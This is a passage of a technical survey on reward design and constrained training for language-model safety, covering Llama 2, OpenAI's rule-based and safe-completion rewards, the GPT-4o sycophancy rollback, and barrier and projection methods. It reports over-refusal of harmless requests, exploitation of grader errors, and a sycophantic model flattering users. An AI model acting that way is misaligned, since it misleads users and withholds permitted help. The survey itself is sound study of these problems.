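Developers rarely publish measurements taken during a deployed model's training, but some have published the reward they used. The three most detailed accounts come from Meta and OpenAI. None includes a multiplier or a limit on average harm, so the rewards as described cannot produce the slow cycle that Stooke and colleagues measured in robots, though they can still lead to overcaution and exploitation of grading errors.

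### Llama 2: one score or the other

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, both with scores from 0 to 1. Each response receives only one of the two scores:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, otherwise

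Training then puts the scores on an unbounded scale, standardizes them and subtracts a KL term.

In one of the paper's examples, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work would earn its safety score of 0.21 on a tagged prompt and its helpfulness score of 0.98 on an untagged one. If its safety score fell to 0.14, it would earn 0.14 on either. This jump need not cause the chattering that switching penalties cause in the theory, where the switch depends on the policy's average cost. The paper's rule is applied to each response separately, so the average reward still changes smoothly as the model shifts probability from one response to another.

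The larger weakness is the threshold's accuracy. On Meta's safety test set, it caught only 55% of unsafe responses, and 11% of the responses it flagged were safe. On an untagged prompt, a harmful response that gets past the threshold receives its full helpfulness score, and training can exploit that error. Meta looked for exploitation by comparing its reward models with a more general one trained on public data. It saw no divergence and suggested that regular updates to the models may have prevented it. The comparison concerned human preferences in general, so it provides little evidence about harm specifically.

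The reward doesn't include helpfulness on tagged prompts, so it gives the model little reason to answer a harmless request that looks dangerous. Meta measured *false refusals* (now more often called over-refusals), in which a model declines a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. The team trained six versions of the model, varying the share of safety data used from 0% to 100% and keeping the helpfulness data the same. With more safety data, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the change.

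### Rule-based rewards: a sum with fitted weights

OpenAI's method from the following year is closer to a fixed penalty. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it refuses, apologizes or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the reward is a sum:

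total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights stay fixed throughout reinforcement learning. The team chose them by generating four responses of differing quality to each training prompt, then fitting the weights so that better responses scored higher than worse ones, ideally by at least one point.

This avoids the difficulty in the two-answer problem, where the target was 30% and a slightly wrong weight made the model give the risky answer always or never. OpenAI's rules instead specify whether the model should refuse or comply with each kind of request, so the designers want an extreme, and any sufficiently large weight pushes the model toward it. The difficult part is now sorting the prompts. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on 90% of the prompts marked for firm refusal and 85% of those marked for compliance.

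Members of the team compared three models without knowing which had written each response:

| Training data | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

An earlier version of the model in the second row was even more cautious. After the first training run on human safety ratings, which made up just 1% of the reward model's data, it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Adding examples of bad refusals to the remaining prompts fixed the problem.

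Anyone who saw only those two models might mistake them for the overcautious and balanced phases of an oscillation. Mu and colleagues describe results after reinforcement learning as "often high variance", and they averaged each score over five checkpoints from near the end of training. This is the closest these accounts come to evidence of instability late in a run. But the average hides any pattern among the five checkpoints, and random drift would also make them differ.

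### Safe-completions: a product

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what safety training rewards. Its earlier models learned to judge the request and then comply or refuse. As a result, the o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that judges the response:

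r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, gives credit for doing the task or for offering safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal. Partial scores and credit for good refusals should help avoid the loss of training signal seen in the driving experiment, where any violation reduced the whole reward to zero.

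The reward h·s equals h − h·(1 − s), so it penalizes the violation, 1 − s, with a weight equal to the response's helpfulness, h. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes the aim as maximizing helpfulness subject to the policy's constraints, but this reward does not enforce a limit on violations. A borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 earns 0.54, while a fully safe answer with h = 0.5 earns only 0.5.

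The penalty is also mild, because the worst possible reward is zero. Suppose a harmful answer has h = 1, a safe alternative earns 0.5, and the safety grader gives only scores of 0 or 1. The harmful answer has the higher expected reward if the grader misses it more than half the time. With a subtracted penalty of 20, the weight Pandit and colleagues used, the grader would have to miss it more than 97.5% of the time. The milder penalty has an advantage on harmless requests, though. If a full answer to one has h = 1 and a cautious reply earns 0.5, the full answer has the higher expected reward under the product unless the grader wrongly flags it more than half the time. With the subtracted penalty, the cautious reply has the higher expected reward once the false-alarm rate exceeds 2.5%.

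OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training, while o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differed in many other ways. Human raters compared responses to 2,000 user prompts related to illicit behavior:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
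| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The raters did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a reasonably independent check on the safety score used in training. They rated a third fewer responses clearly unsafe in the controlled pair and half as many in the production pair. On 620 separate prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader found moderate or high harm in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the controlled pair, safe-completions did slightly worse on clearly malicious requests for help with illicit acts.

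The paper reports helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1, averaged over safe responses only. It gives no single rate of over-refusal. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from more useful refusals, rather than from answering harmless requests that the older training would have refused.

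### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest public case of a reward change making a deployed model behave worse is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

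Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes to a weighted sum can cause a problem only in combination. Suppose the original reward falls by 0.3 for each unit of flattery, and two changes each add 0.2 per unit. With either change alone, each unit of flattery still lowers the reward by 0.1. With both, each unit raises the reward by 0.1, so training encourages flattery.

OpenAI changed the mix of rewards, the model's behavior shifted once, and the company restored the previous model. This was not a multiplier cycle, and OpenAI's account mentions no multiplier or cost limit. It was more like reward hacking, since the results that OpenAI was watching, from offline evaluations and user trials, were positive. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. An adjustable multiplier could have offset the new reward automatically,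 but only if OpenAI had already been measuring sycophancy as a cost.

### What the 2026 documents add

Recent system cards and model cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, mostly give results for finished models. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) also describes training, including reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests to improve the refusal boundary, with techniques similar to safe-completions in some areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improves on its predecessors in both respects. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

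Oscillation alone can't easily explain improvement in both helpfulness and safety, because a multiplier that rises and falls mainly trades one for the other. When both improve, something else has probably changed, such as the data or the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

One pair of models does show the expected trade-off. According to *Section 8*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), the new model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6, but failed on 2.2% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7%. Almost all of the increase in failures came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added to the evaluation. An oscillating penalty on harm in general would more likely have affected many categories.

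### Why swings between versions prove little

A released model is usually a single point from its training run, and one point cannot show whether the cost was rising, falling or steady. Comparing releases doesn't solve this, because developers change many things between them:

- **Data.** The model that refused everything and the rise in Llama 2's false refusals both came from the training data.
- **Policy.** Along with safe-completions, OpenAI began allowing general information on some topics where its models had previously refused, so more compliance was intended.
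- **Training methods.** On a set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor 59%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits new training techniques.
- **Instructions.** Adding the refusal policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, made Grok 4 refuse far more harmful requests, as xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports. Anthropic likewise used system-prompt updates to deal with most of the regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Neither change required retraining.
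- **Evaluation.** OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

If a company tightens its training after a harmful incident and loosens it after complaints about refusals, its models may alternate between caution and compliance from one version to the next, even if every training run was stable.

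### What would settle the matter

A developer could settle the question for a given model by publishing, for every training step, the average cost, the multiplier, and the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless prompts. The first two would allow the same lag test as in the robot experiments, and the refusal rate would show whether the model becomes overcautious when the cost is low. The developer has to use the same grader throughout, and should repeat the run with several random seeds and publish each curve separately. If the penalty weight is fixed, the multiplier would be constant and couldn't explain any regular waves in the cost.

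This requires little data. Llama 2's reinforcement learning lasted 200 to 400 updates, which would mean at most 400 rows per seed. Repeating the runs is the main expense, but a smaller model would be a good start. Mu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on a model trained with about 0.5% of the computation of their largest one. Stable curves at that size would not guarantee stability in the largest model, but regular swings would be the first direct evidence that a developer's own training recipe oscillates.

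## Theory: what barrier and projection methods guarantee

Barrier and projection methods act before the cost exceeds the limit, whereas a multiplier rises only afterward. Both types of method can keep every policy in a training run feasible, but the proofs rely on assumptions that fit small convex problems much better than neural networks.

### The logarithmic barrier and the central path

The barrier method dates from the 1960s, when Fiacco and McCormick proposed it as the "sequential unconstrained minimization technique". *Interior-point methods*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on convex optimization, gives the modern version:

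1. Start from a policy strictly inside the limit, and choose a weight μ.
2. Maximize the reward plus μ·log(slack).
3. Divide μ by a constant, typically 10 to 20, and repeat step 2 from the solution just found.

As μ shrinks, the solutions trace the *central path*, a curve that stays inside the limit and ends at the best feasible policy. Starting with a tiny μ would skip the loop, but the objective would be hard to maximize because its curvature changes quickly near the limit.

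In the running example, where the limit is 0.5 and the correct multiplier is 0.1, the barrier solution is the point where the pull of the reward equals the push of the barrier:

0.2·(1 − x) = μ/(0.5 − x)

| Barrier weight μ | Cost x at the solution | Implied multiplier | Reward lost | Largest stable gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.415 | 0.117 | 0.0093 | 1.3 |
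| 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.102 | 0.00099 | 0.19 |

The gradient of the barrier term is −μ/(d − J_C) times the gradient of the cost, so a barrier acts like a penalty whose weight is μ divided by the current slack, d − J_C. This weight is the *implied multiplier*. It does not accumulate past errors, so it has none of the lag that makes an ordinary multiplier overshoot.

For a fixed μ, a barrier also rules out cycling if the gradients are exact and the steps are small. Every update then increases the same function, so training can't return to an earlier point, where its value was lower. This argument doesn't need convexity, so it applies to neural networks too.

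The barrier also solves the two-answer problem, where no fixed weight makes the best policy the only optimum. Training now maximizes p + μ·log(0.3 − p), whose only maximum is at p = 0.3 − μ. For μ = 0.01, the model gives the risky answer 29% of the time.

### How much reward the barrier gives up

In a convex problem with m limits, the barrier solution earns at most mμ less than the best feasible policy. To see why, take one limit and write λ for the implied multiplier. At the barrier solution, the gradient of the reward exactly cancels λ times the gradient of the cost, so the Lagrangian is flat there. If the reward is concave and the cost is convex, a flat point is the Lagrangian's maximum, so

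D(λ) = J_R + λ·slack = J_R + μ

D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, so the loss is at most μ. Each additional limit adds μ to this bound. In the table, the losses of 0.0093 and 0.00099 are just under the bounds of 0.01 and 0.001.

The proof fails if the stationary point is not a maximum. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) states the same bound for neural policies but assumes without proof that this point is a maximum.

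### Why classical methods use Newton steps

The main practical difficulty is the barrier's curvature, shown in the last column of the table. In the example, it is μ/slack², which grows from 1.4 to 10.4 as μ falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Gradient steps have to be small enough for the part of the barrier that curves most sharply, which makes progress slow everywhere else.

Classical interior-point methods avoid this with Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. For the barrier term alone, the step size is μ/slack divided by μ/slack², which equals the slack, so steps are tiny close to the limit and large far from it. Lecture notes from MIT derive the same result for many variables.

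Suppose μ = 0.001, the best slack is 0.0098, and the policy has drifted to a slack of 0.001. Newton's method brings the slack to its best value in six steps: 0.0019, 0.0034, 0.0057, 0.0081, 0.0095 and 0.0098. A gradient step of size 0.1 overshoots to a slack of 0.091, and the policy needs about 11 more steps to return.

The *Convex Optimization* lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel report that the number of Newton steps is usually in the tens and grows very slowly with problem size. The proof of the worst-case bound requires *self-concordance*, a limit on how quickly the curvature can change.

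Neither Newton steps nor self-concordance carries over to a large model. Newton steps use the curvature matrix, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter network. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can construct a self-concordant barrier for a limit whose formula is unknown, as it is for harm. Popular optimizers such as Adam rescale their steps based on the recent size of the gradients rather than the slack.

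Without this rescaling, a barrier can keep the cost oscillating. With μ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.3, the cost in the example never settles and jumps around between about 0.44 and 0.496, always inside the limit. With a step size above about 0.37, an update can cross the limit. The slack is then negative, so the penalty μ/slack is also negative and rewards harm. At a step size of 0.4, a policy with a cost of 0.501 would jump to 0.94.

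### What noise does to a barrier

Noisy cost estimates cause the same reversal even if the policy never crosses the limit. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. At the solution for μ = 0.01, the true slack is 0.085, so the policy looks infeasible about 4% of the time. At the solution for μ = 0.001, the slack is a fifth of a standard deviation, so it looks infeasible about 42% of the time. When the policy looks infeasible, the logarithm is undefined and the gradient formula pushes toward higher cost.

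Slack estimates that stay positive are misleading too. At the solution for μ = 0.01, an estimate one standard deviation too low gives an implied multiplier of 0.28, and one that is one standard deviation too high gives 0.07. Their average is 0.18, well above the correct 0.117, so moderate noise tends to make the policy overcautious. Usmanova and colleagues prove that the estimated barrier gradient is biased in general and can be heavy-tailed, so very large errors are not very rare. The bias and heavy tails both come from dividing by a noisy slack estimate that may be close to zero.

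Averaging more samples helps, but reducing the 42% to 4% would take about 76 times as many. A developer could instead set a floor and use it in place of any lower slack estimate. With μ and the floor both at 0.001, the implied multiplier could never exceed 1. This avoids the reversal, but it turns the barrier into a steep, finite penalty, which cannot guarantee that the policy stays inside the limit.

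### A step size tied to the slack

Usmanova and colleagues replace Newton's rescaling with a rule for the step size. Their method, LB-SGD, first subtracts a margin for noise from the estimated slack, which gives a pessimistic value α. It then limits the length of the step to

α / (2|θ| + √(Mα))

where θ is how fast the cost changes in the direction of the step, and M is an upper bound on the cost's curvature. A step this short uses at most half of the slack, so a feasible policy stays feasible. A second condition keeps the step small enough for the barrier's own curvature.

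In the running example, M is zero and θ is 1, so the limit is α/2. With a margin of two standard deviations, one measurement at a slack of 0.085 would typically give α = −0.015, and the method could not take a step. Averaging 16 measurements gives α = 0.06 and allows a step of up to 0.03.

To provide this safety in convex problems where the algorithm sees only noisy values, Usmanova and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε³ times as many samples as good methods for known limits, where ε is the target accuracy. At ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Without convexity, they guarantee only that the method approaches a *KKT point*, where no small feasible change would increase the reward to first order, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

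### The safe-exploration theorem

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to reinforcement learning and prove a stronger result. The work, first posted in December 2023, makes five assumptions:

- The logarithm of each action's probability has bounded first and second derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters.
- Training starts from a known policy with some slack on every limit.
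- Whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change in its parameters increases the slack on all of them at some minimum rate.
- Every direction in parameter space either has no effect on the action probabilities or has at least some minimum effect. Formally, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher information matrix stays above a constant F_min.
- The policy class is rich enough to keep a certain approximation error, ε_bias, small.

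The algorithm then needs about 1/ε⁶ samples to bring the last policy's reward to within roughly ε, plus a term proportional to √ε_bias, of the best possible reward. With m limits, T updates and a failure probability of δ per limit and update, every policy along the way is feasible with probability at least 1 − mTδ.

The central step is a bound on the lost reward, which extends the classical one:

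lost reward ≤ mμ + (√ε_bias / (1 − γ))·(1 + λ₁ + … + λ_m) + (M_h / F_min)·‖G‖

Here λ₁ to λ_m are the implied multipliers, G is the gradient of the barrier objective, and M_h is the bound on the second derivatives. The first term is the loss from the convex case. The second is the loss from an imperfect policy class, and it grows as the policy approaches a limit. The third disappears as training converges.

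At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million samples, and halving ε multiplies that by 64. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a method that needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but only keeps the average violation over training at zero. By that comparison, keeping every policy feasible takes 1/ε² times as many samples, or 100 times as many at ε = 0.1.

The omitted constants include a factor of (1 − γ)^−(10+12m), which is 10⁴⁴ for one limit and γ = 0.99. This worst-case bound is a poor guide to how many samples a real run would take, but nobody could collect enough data for the theorem's guarantee to apply to a realistic task.

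"Safe with high probability" here describes a whole training run, so a 99% guarantee means that at most one run in a hundred includes an infeasible policy. The guarantee doesn't restrict how badly that policy breaks the limit. Making the guarantee stricter takes fairly few extra samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. For one limit and 1,000 updates, a 1% risk over the run requires δ = 0.00001, which takes about 2.5 times as many samples as δ = 0.01.

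### Which assumptions survive in a neural network

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* notes that safety during learning typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe initial policy. Boyd and colleagues describe the standard way to find a feasible starting point, a preliminary *phase I* that ignores the objective and minimizes the largest constraint violation. For a language model, phase I would mean training only to reduce harm, and a model that refuses nearly everything would usually qualify as a feasible start.

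But training that starts very cautiously can get stuck. Take the non-convex problem from the discussion of fixed weights, minimizing cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5, where x = 0 is as cautious as possible and the solution is x = 0.524. With μ = 0.01, gradient training that starts at x = 0.03 ends at 0.503, close to the solution, but training that starts at 0.02 ends at 0. The objective is almost flat near x = 0, so the barrier's gradient, though weak, is stronger than the objective's. A language model that almost never answers risky-looking prompts could get stuck in a similar way, because it rarely produces an answer that earns reward.

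**Accurate costs.** The theorem covers random error in the cost estimates, which averaging reduces, but not a consistent bias in the cost model. A larger μ keeps the solution feasible under larger underestimates of cost. In the running example, if the cost model underestimates cost by 0.05, the solution for μ = 0.01 has a true cost of 0.465 and is still feasible, while the solution for μ = 0.001 has a true cost of 0.540 and is infeasible.

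LB-SGD needs an upper bound on the cost's curvature to keep its steps small enough to be safe. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that this bound can be estimated for networks with smooth activation functions, although an overestimate slows training. They point out that no method can guarantee safety without assumptions about the constraints. The safety proof doesn't cover standard language-model training, because that uses a preset learning rate and often takes several steps on the same batch of responses.

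Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, show how well barriers work when the problem is convex. They add a log barrier to a linear program that computes the value of every action in every state. The error shrinks in proportion to the barrier weight μ, and gradient descent converges exponentially fast. The program's constraints define the correct values, not safety requirements. The theory also covers only problems small enough to store one number per state and action.

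Without convexity, even the mμ bound can fail. In the cosine problem with μ = 0.01, the good solution falls short of the optimum by 0.0102, slightly more than the bound allows, and the overcautious one falls short by 0.134.

Ni and Kamgarpour rely instead on the assumption about F_min, which fits language models poorly. They prove that it fails for *softmax* policies, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, as the policy approaches certainty about its actions. Language models are often nearly certain of the next fragment of text. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region would restore the assumption, but F_min could still be tiny.

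The proof that every policy is feasible needs only the first three assumptions. A barrier method's safety guarantee should therefore be more reliable in a neural network than its guarantee of near-optimal reward.

The third assumption is harder to meet when there are several limits. With one limit, it only requires that the cost isn't flat near the limit. Suppose a developer limits both harmful answers and needless refusals. If the model is close to both limits and can reduce one only by increasing the other, no change increases both slacks, so the assumption fails. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this assumption the policy can get exponentially close to a limit. The number of runs per update in their guarantee then grows like e^(4/μ), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.1.

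### Projecting an update onto the limit

A projection leaves the objective alone and corrects the update. Let Δ₀ be the change in parameters that training would make for the sake of reward, and let b be the gradient of the cost. The method finds the change Δ closest to Δ₀ that satisfies

b·Δ ≤ slack

This treats the cost as a straight line near the current policy. If Δ₀ already satisfies the condition, it stays as it is. Otherwise the answer is

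Δ = Δ₀ − κ·b, where κ = (b·Δ₀ − slack)/‖b‖²

κ acts as a multiplier that the method recomputes at each update, so past violations do not accumulate here either. In the running example with a step size of 1, the reward alone would move a policy at 0.49 up by 0.102, but the projection cuts this to 0.01. At the limit, κ is exactly 0.1 and the policy stays there, without the permanent gap that a barrier leaves.

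It works this well because the cost in the example is linear. If the cost were x² with a limit of 0.25, a policy at 0.4 could move up by up to 0.1125, which would raise its cost to 0.263, above the limit. The error grows with the square of the step, which is why constrained policy optimization (CPO) also limits the KL divergence of each update.

Noise makes a projection method push the policy back and forth across the limit. With a step size of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, each update near the limit moves the policy to where the latest estimate puts the limit, so the cost varies around 0.5 and is too high about half the time. With smaller steps, the incentive to earn reward still limits how far each update can raise the cost, but nothing limits the downward corrections, so the policy becomes overcautious on average.

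A gentler version lets each update use only part of the slack. *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) develops this as *safe gradient flow*, which limits the cost's rate of increase to a constant times the slack. In the running example with a constant of 1, training follows the reward alone until x = 0.375. After that, the slack shrinks by 63% per unit of time, and the cost approaches the limit without crossing it.

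Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, use a version for finite steps that adds an allowance for curvature:

b·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2δ) ≤ γδ·slack

Here δ is the step size and γ is a constant that sets how much of the slack an update may use. If the cost's curvature is at most 1/δ and γδ is at most 1, a feasible policy stays feasible. In the x² example with δ = 0.5 and γδ = 1, a policy at 0.4 can move up by at most 0.1, which puts it exactly on the limit. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage over interior-point and multiplier methods, which do not guarantee feasibility at every step on their own.

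*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends the method to costs estimated from samples. With enough episodes per update, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. That probability applies to each update separately. If it is 99.9% and failures are independent, a run of 1,000 updates stays safe only about 37% of the time.

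Projection methods can also stall. If the policy's cost is 0.1 over the limit and the largest permitted step lowers it by only 0.05, no permitted step reaches the limit, and the algorithm needs a separate recovery rule. When the policy is within the limit, the method by Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés converges only to the neighborhood of a KKT point, so it can end at a mediocre policy.

### Control barrier functions

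Control engineers apply the same idea to actions. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed it with cars in mind. A designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. Every action must then satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. A system that starts in a safe state and obeys this rule never leaves the safe states, a property called *forward invariance*.

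For a robot driving toward a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in meters. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second from 4 meters away and up to 0.5 meters per second from 1 meter away. A *safety filter* enforces the rule by changing each proposed action as little as possible. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this change as a multiplier times a direction that is fixed for each state, the same form as the projected update.

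The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older filters that typically act only at the edge of the safe set. These filters can chatter, because a small measurement error at that edge switches them on or off. A control barrier function acts more gradually, unless α is large. The controller must also act often enough. With α = 0.5 and one decision every 3 seconds, the rule would let the robot travel 1.5 times its remaining distance to the wall before the next check.

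A filter can also stop a robot short of its goal. If an obstacle lies directly in the way, the filter may cancel the robot's forward motion without substituting another. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that such stopping points occur only on the edge of the safe set, and that changing α doesn't remove them. In two dimensions, a bounded obstacle always creates at least one. Some are harmless in practice because a tiny disturbance frees the robot, but others attract it from a region of starting positions. A filter can even create a *limit cycle*, in which the robot loops forever without hitting anything or reaching its goal. In two dimensions, suitable settings prevent these cycles.

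Sometimes no action passes the test. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between safety and the physical limits of motors and brakes. A car traveling at 10 meters per second that can slow by 5 meters per second each second needs 10 meters to stop. If it is 8 meters from a wall, no filter can prevent a crash, so h has to depend on speed as well as distance.

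For a language model, the designer knows exactly how each action changes the state, because the model adds a fragment to the text. Defining h would be harder, because it would have to measure how far an unfinished response is from becoming harmful. A developer would have to learn h from examples, and the filter would then guarantee only that the learned measure stays positive.

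## Experiments with barrier and projection methods

Barrier and projection methods are meant to keep the cost below the limit throughout training. With neural policies and noisy cost estimates, they often fail, and some finish training over the limit as often as a plain multiplier method does. Most of the evidence comes from the same simulated robots used to test multiplier methods, usually with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million simulated steps per run.

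### Constrained policy optimization

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO), the best-known projection method, in 2017. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that CPO approximates its limit on the KL divergence of each update as ½·ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ, where Δ is the change in the policy's parameters and the matrix H measures how quickly the policy's behavior changes with them. The steps that satisfy this condition form the *trust region*. If one of them also meets the linear estimate of the cost limit, CPO moves in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and ν is a multiplier calculated for this update alone.

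If the policy is so far over the limit that no allowed step reaches it, CPO ignores the reward and takes the largest allowed step toward lower cost:

Δ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b)·H⁻¹b

This *recovery step* lets CPO start from an infeasible policy, which a log barrier cannot do.

CPO's theory bounds how far the cost can exceed its limit after one update, but the bound is loose. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the excess is at most √(2δ)·γ·A/(1 − γ)². Here A is the most that the new policy's choice of actions changes expected future cost in any state. With common settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times A. If A were 0.1, an update could exceed a limit of 25 by 140 without contradicting the theorem.

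In 2019, Achiam and two other OpenAI researchers tested CPO against plain multipliers on Safety Gym. Belouadah and colleagues cite that study as evidence that simpler methods, which use gradients but not H, can match or beat CPO. A likely reason is the noise in cost estimates, which can leave a projection method over the limit about half the time. The results in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) fit this explanation. On eight tasks with a limit of 25, CPO's average final cost ranged from 16 to 34. It was over the limit on five tasks, two of them by less than 1. The standard multiplier was over on four tasks, but by larger margins. CPO also runs more slowly, taking 22–32% longer in experiments by Sun and colleagues.

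### A log barrier on PPO

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu and colleagues published in October 2019, adds a log barrier to PPO. PPO limits its updates by *clipping*. Once an action's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%, changing it further no longer improves the objective. IPO maximizes this clipped objective plus μ·log(slack).

The team compared IPO with CPO and a multiplier method on three simulated robot tasks, running each experiment ten times. In Point-Gather, a robot collects apples and should average at most 0.1 bombs per episode. The multiplier method found as good a policy as IPO on this task, but its results varied much more during training. On a circling task, the multiplier method did worst of the three, and on a running task it met the limit but earned the least reward. The team had tuned the multiplier method with a grid search, and it partly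 blames a poor starting value and learning rate for the failure on the circling task.

In the Point-Gather experiment, an untrained robot collects about 0.8 bombs per episode, eight times the limit, where IPO's logarithmic barrier is undefined. Belouadah and colleagues list IPO's need for a feasible starting policy as a weakness, and the published algorithm has no step for reaching one. The code must have used something finite in place of the barrier until the policy became feasible.

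With the bomb limit raised to 1, both IPO and CPO earned almost as much reward as training without a limit. CPO's policy collected about 1 bomb per episode, more than the untrained robot, while IPO's collected about 0.25. A barrier rewards a policy for staying further below the limit, even when the limit does not restrict the reward, whereas CPO gives no reward for collecting fewer bombs once the policy is within the limit.

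IPO did much worse in the 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, which covered nine tasks with five runs each. Its average cost near the end of training exceeded the limit of 25 on eight tasks, by 0.6 to 9.7. The standard multiplier method exceeded the limit on four. A true barrier cannot settle outside the limit, so a finite substitute must again have determined the updates. The settings also put IPO at a disadvantage. Belouadah and colleagues list a single penalty setting for it, while Liu and colleagues search for a suitable μ on each task. That search is fairly easy, because reward and cost both rise as μ falls.

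### Smoothed barriers

A smoothed barrier explicitly replaces the logarithm near and beyond the limit with a function that is finite everywhere. Training can then start from any policy, but the penalty has a maximum strength, which may be too weak to balance the reward.

Milosevic and colleagues tested one such method, P2BPO, which penalizes log(1 + e^(J_C − d)). It met the limit on only three of eight tasks, and its cost was 125 on CarButton, where a simulated car presses buttons among hazards. They suspect it failed because it lacks a penalty coefficient. The penalty's slope, which acts as the weight on cost, supports this explanation because it never exceeds 1. The best fixed weights that Spoor and colleagues found at the same limit went up to 4.33. The comparison is rough because the two studies may scale costs differently, but a weight that cannot exceed 1 is probably too weak for some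 tasks.

### Following the central path

Milosevic and colleagues set out to get the benefits of a barrier without its permanent gap. Their June 2025 method, C3PO, simplifies an earlier one called C-TRPO, which puts the barrier in the trust region instead of the objective. C-TRPO measures the distance between two policies as their KL divergence plus β times

−u − log(1 − u)

where u is the fraction of the current slack that the update would use. The distance grows without bound as u approaches 1, so an allowed step never uses all the slack.

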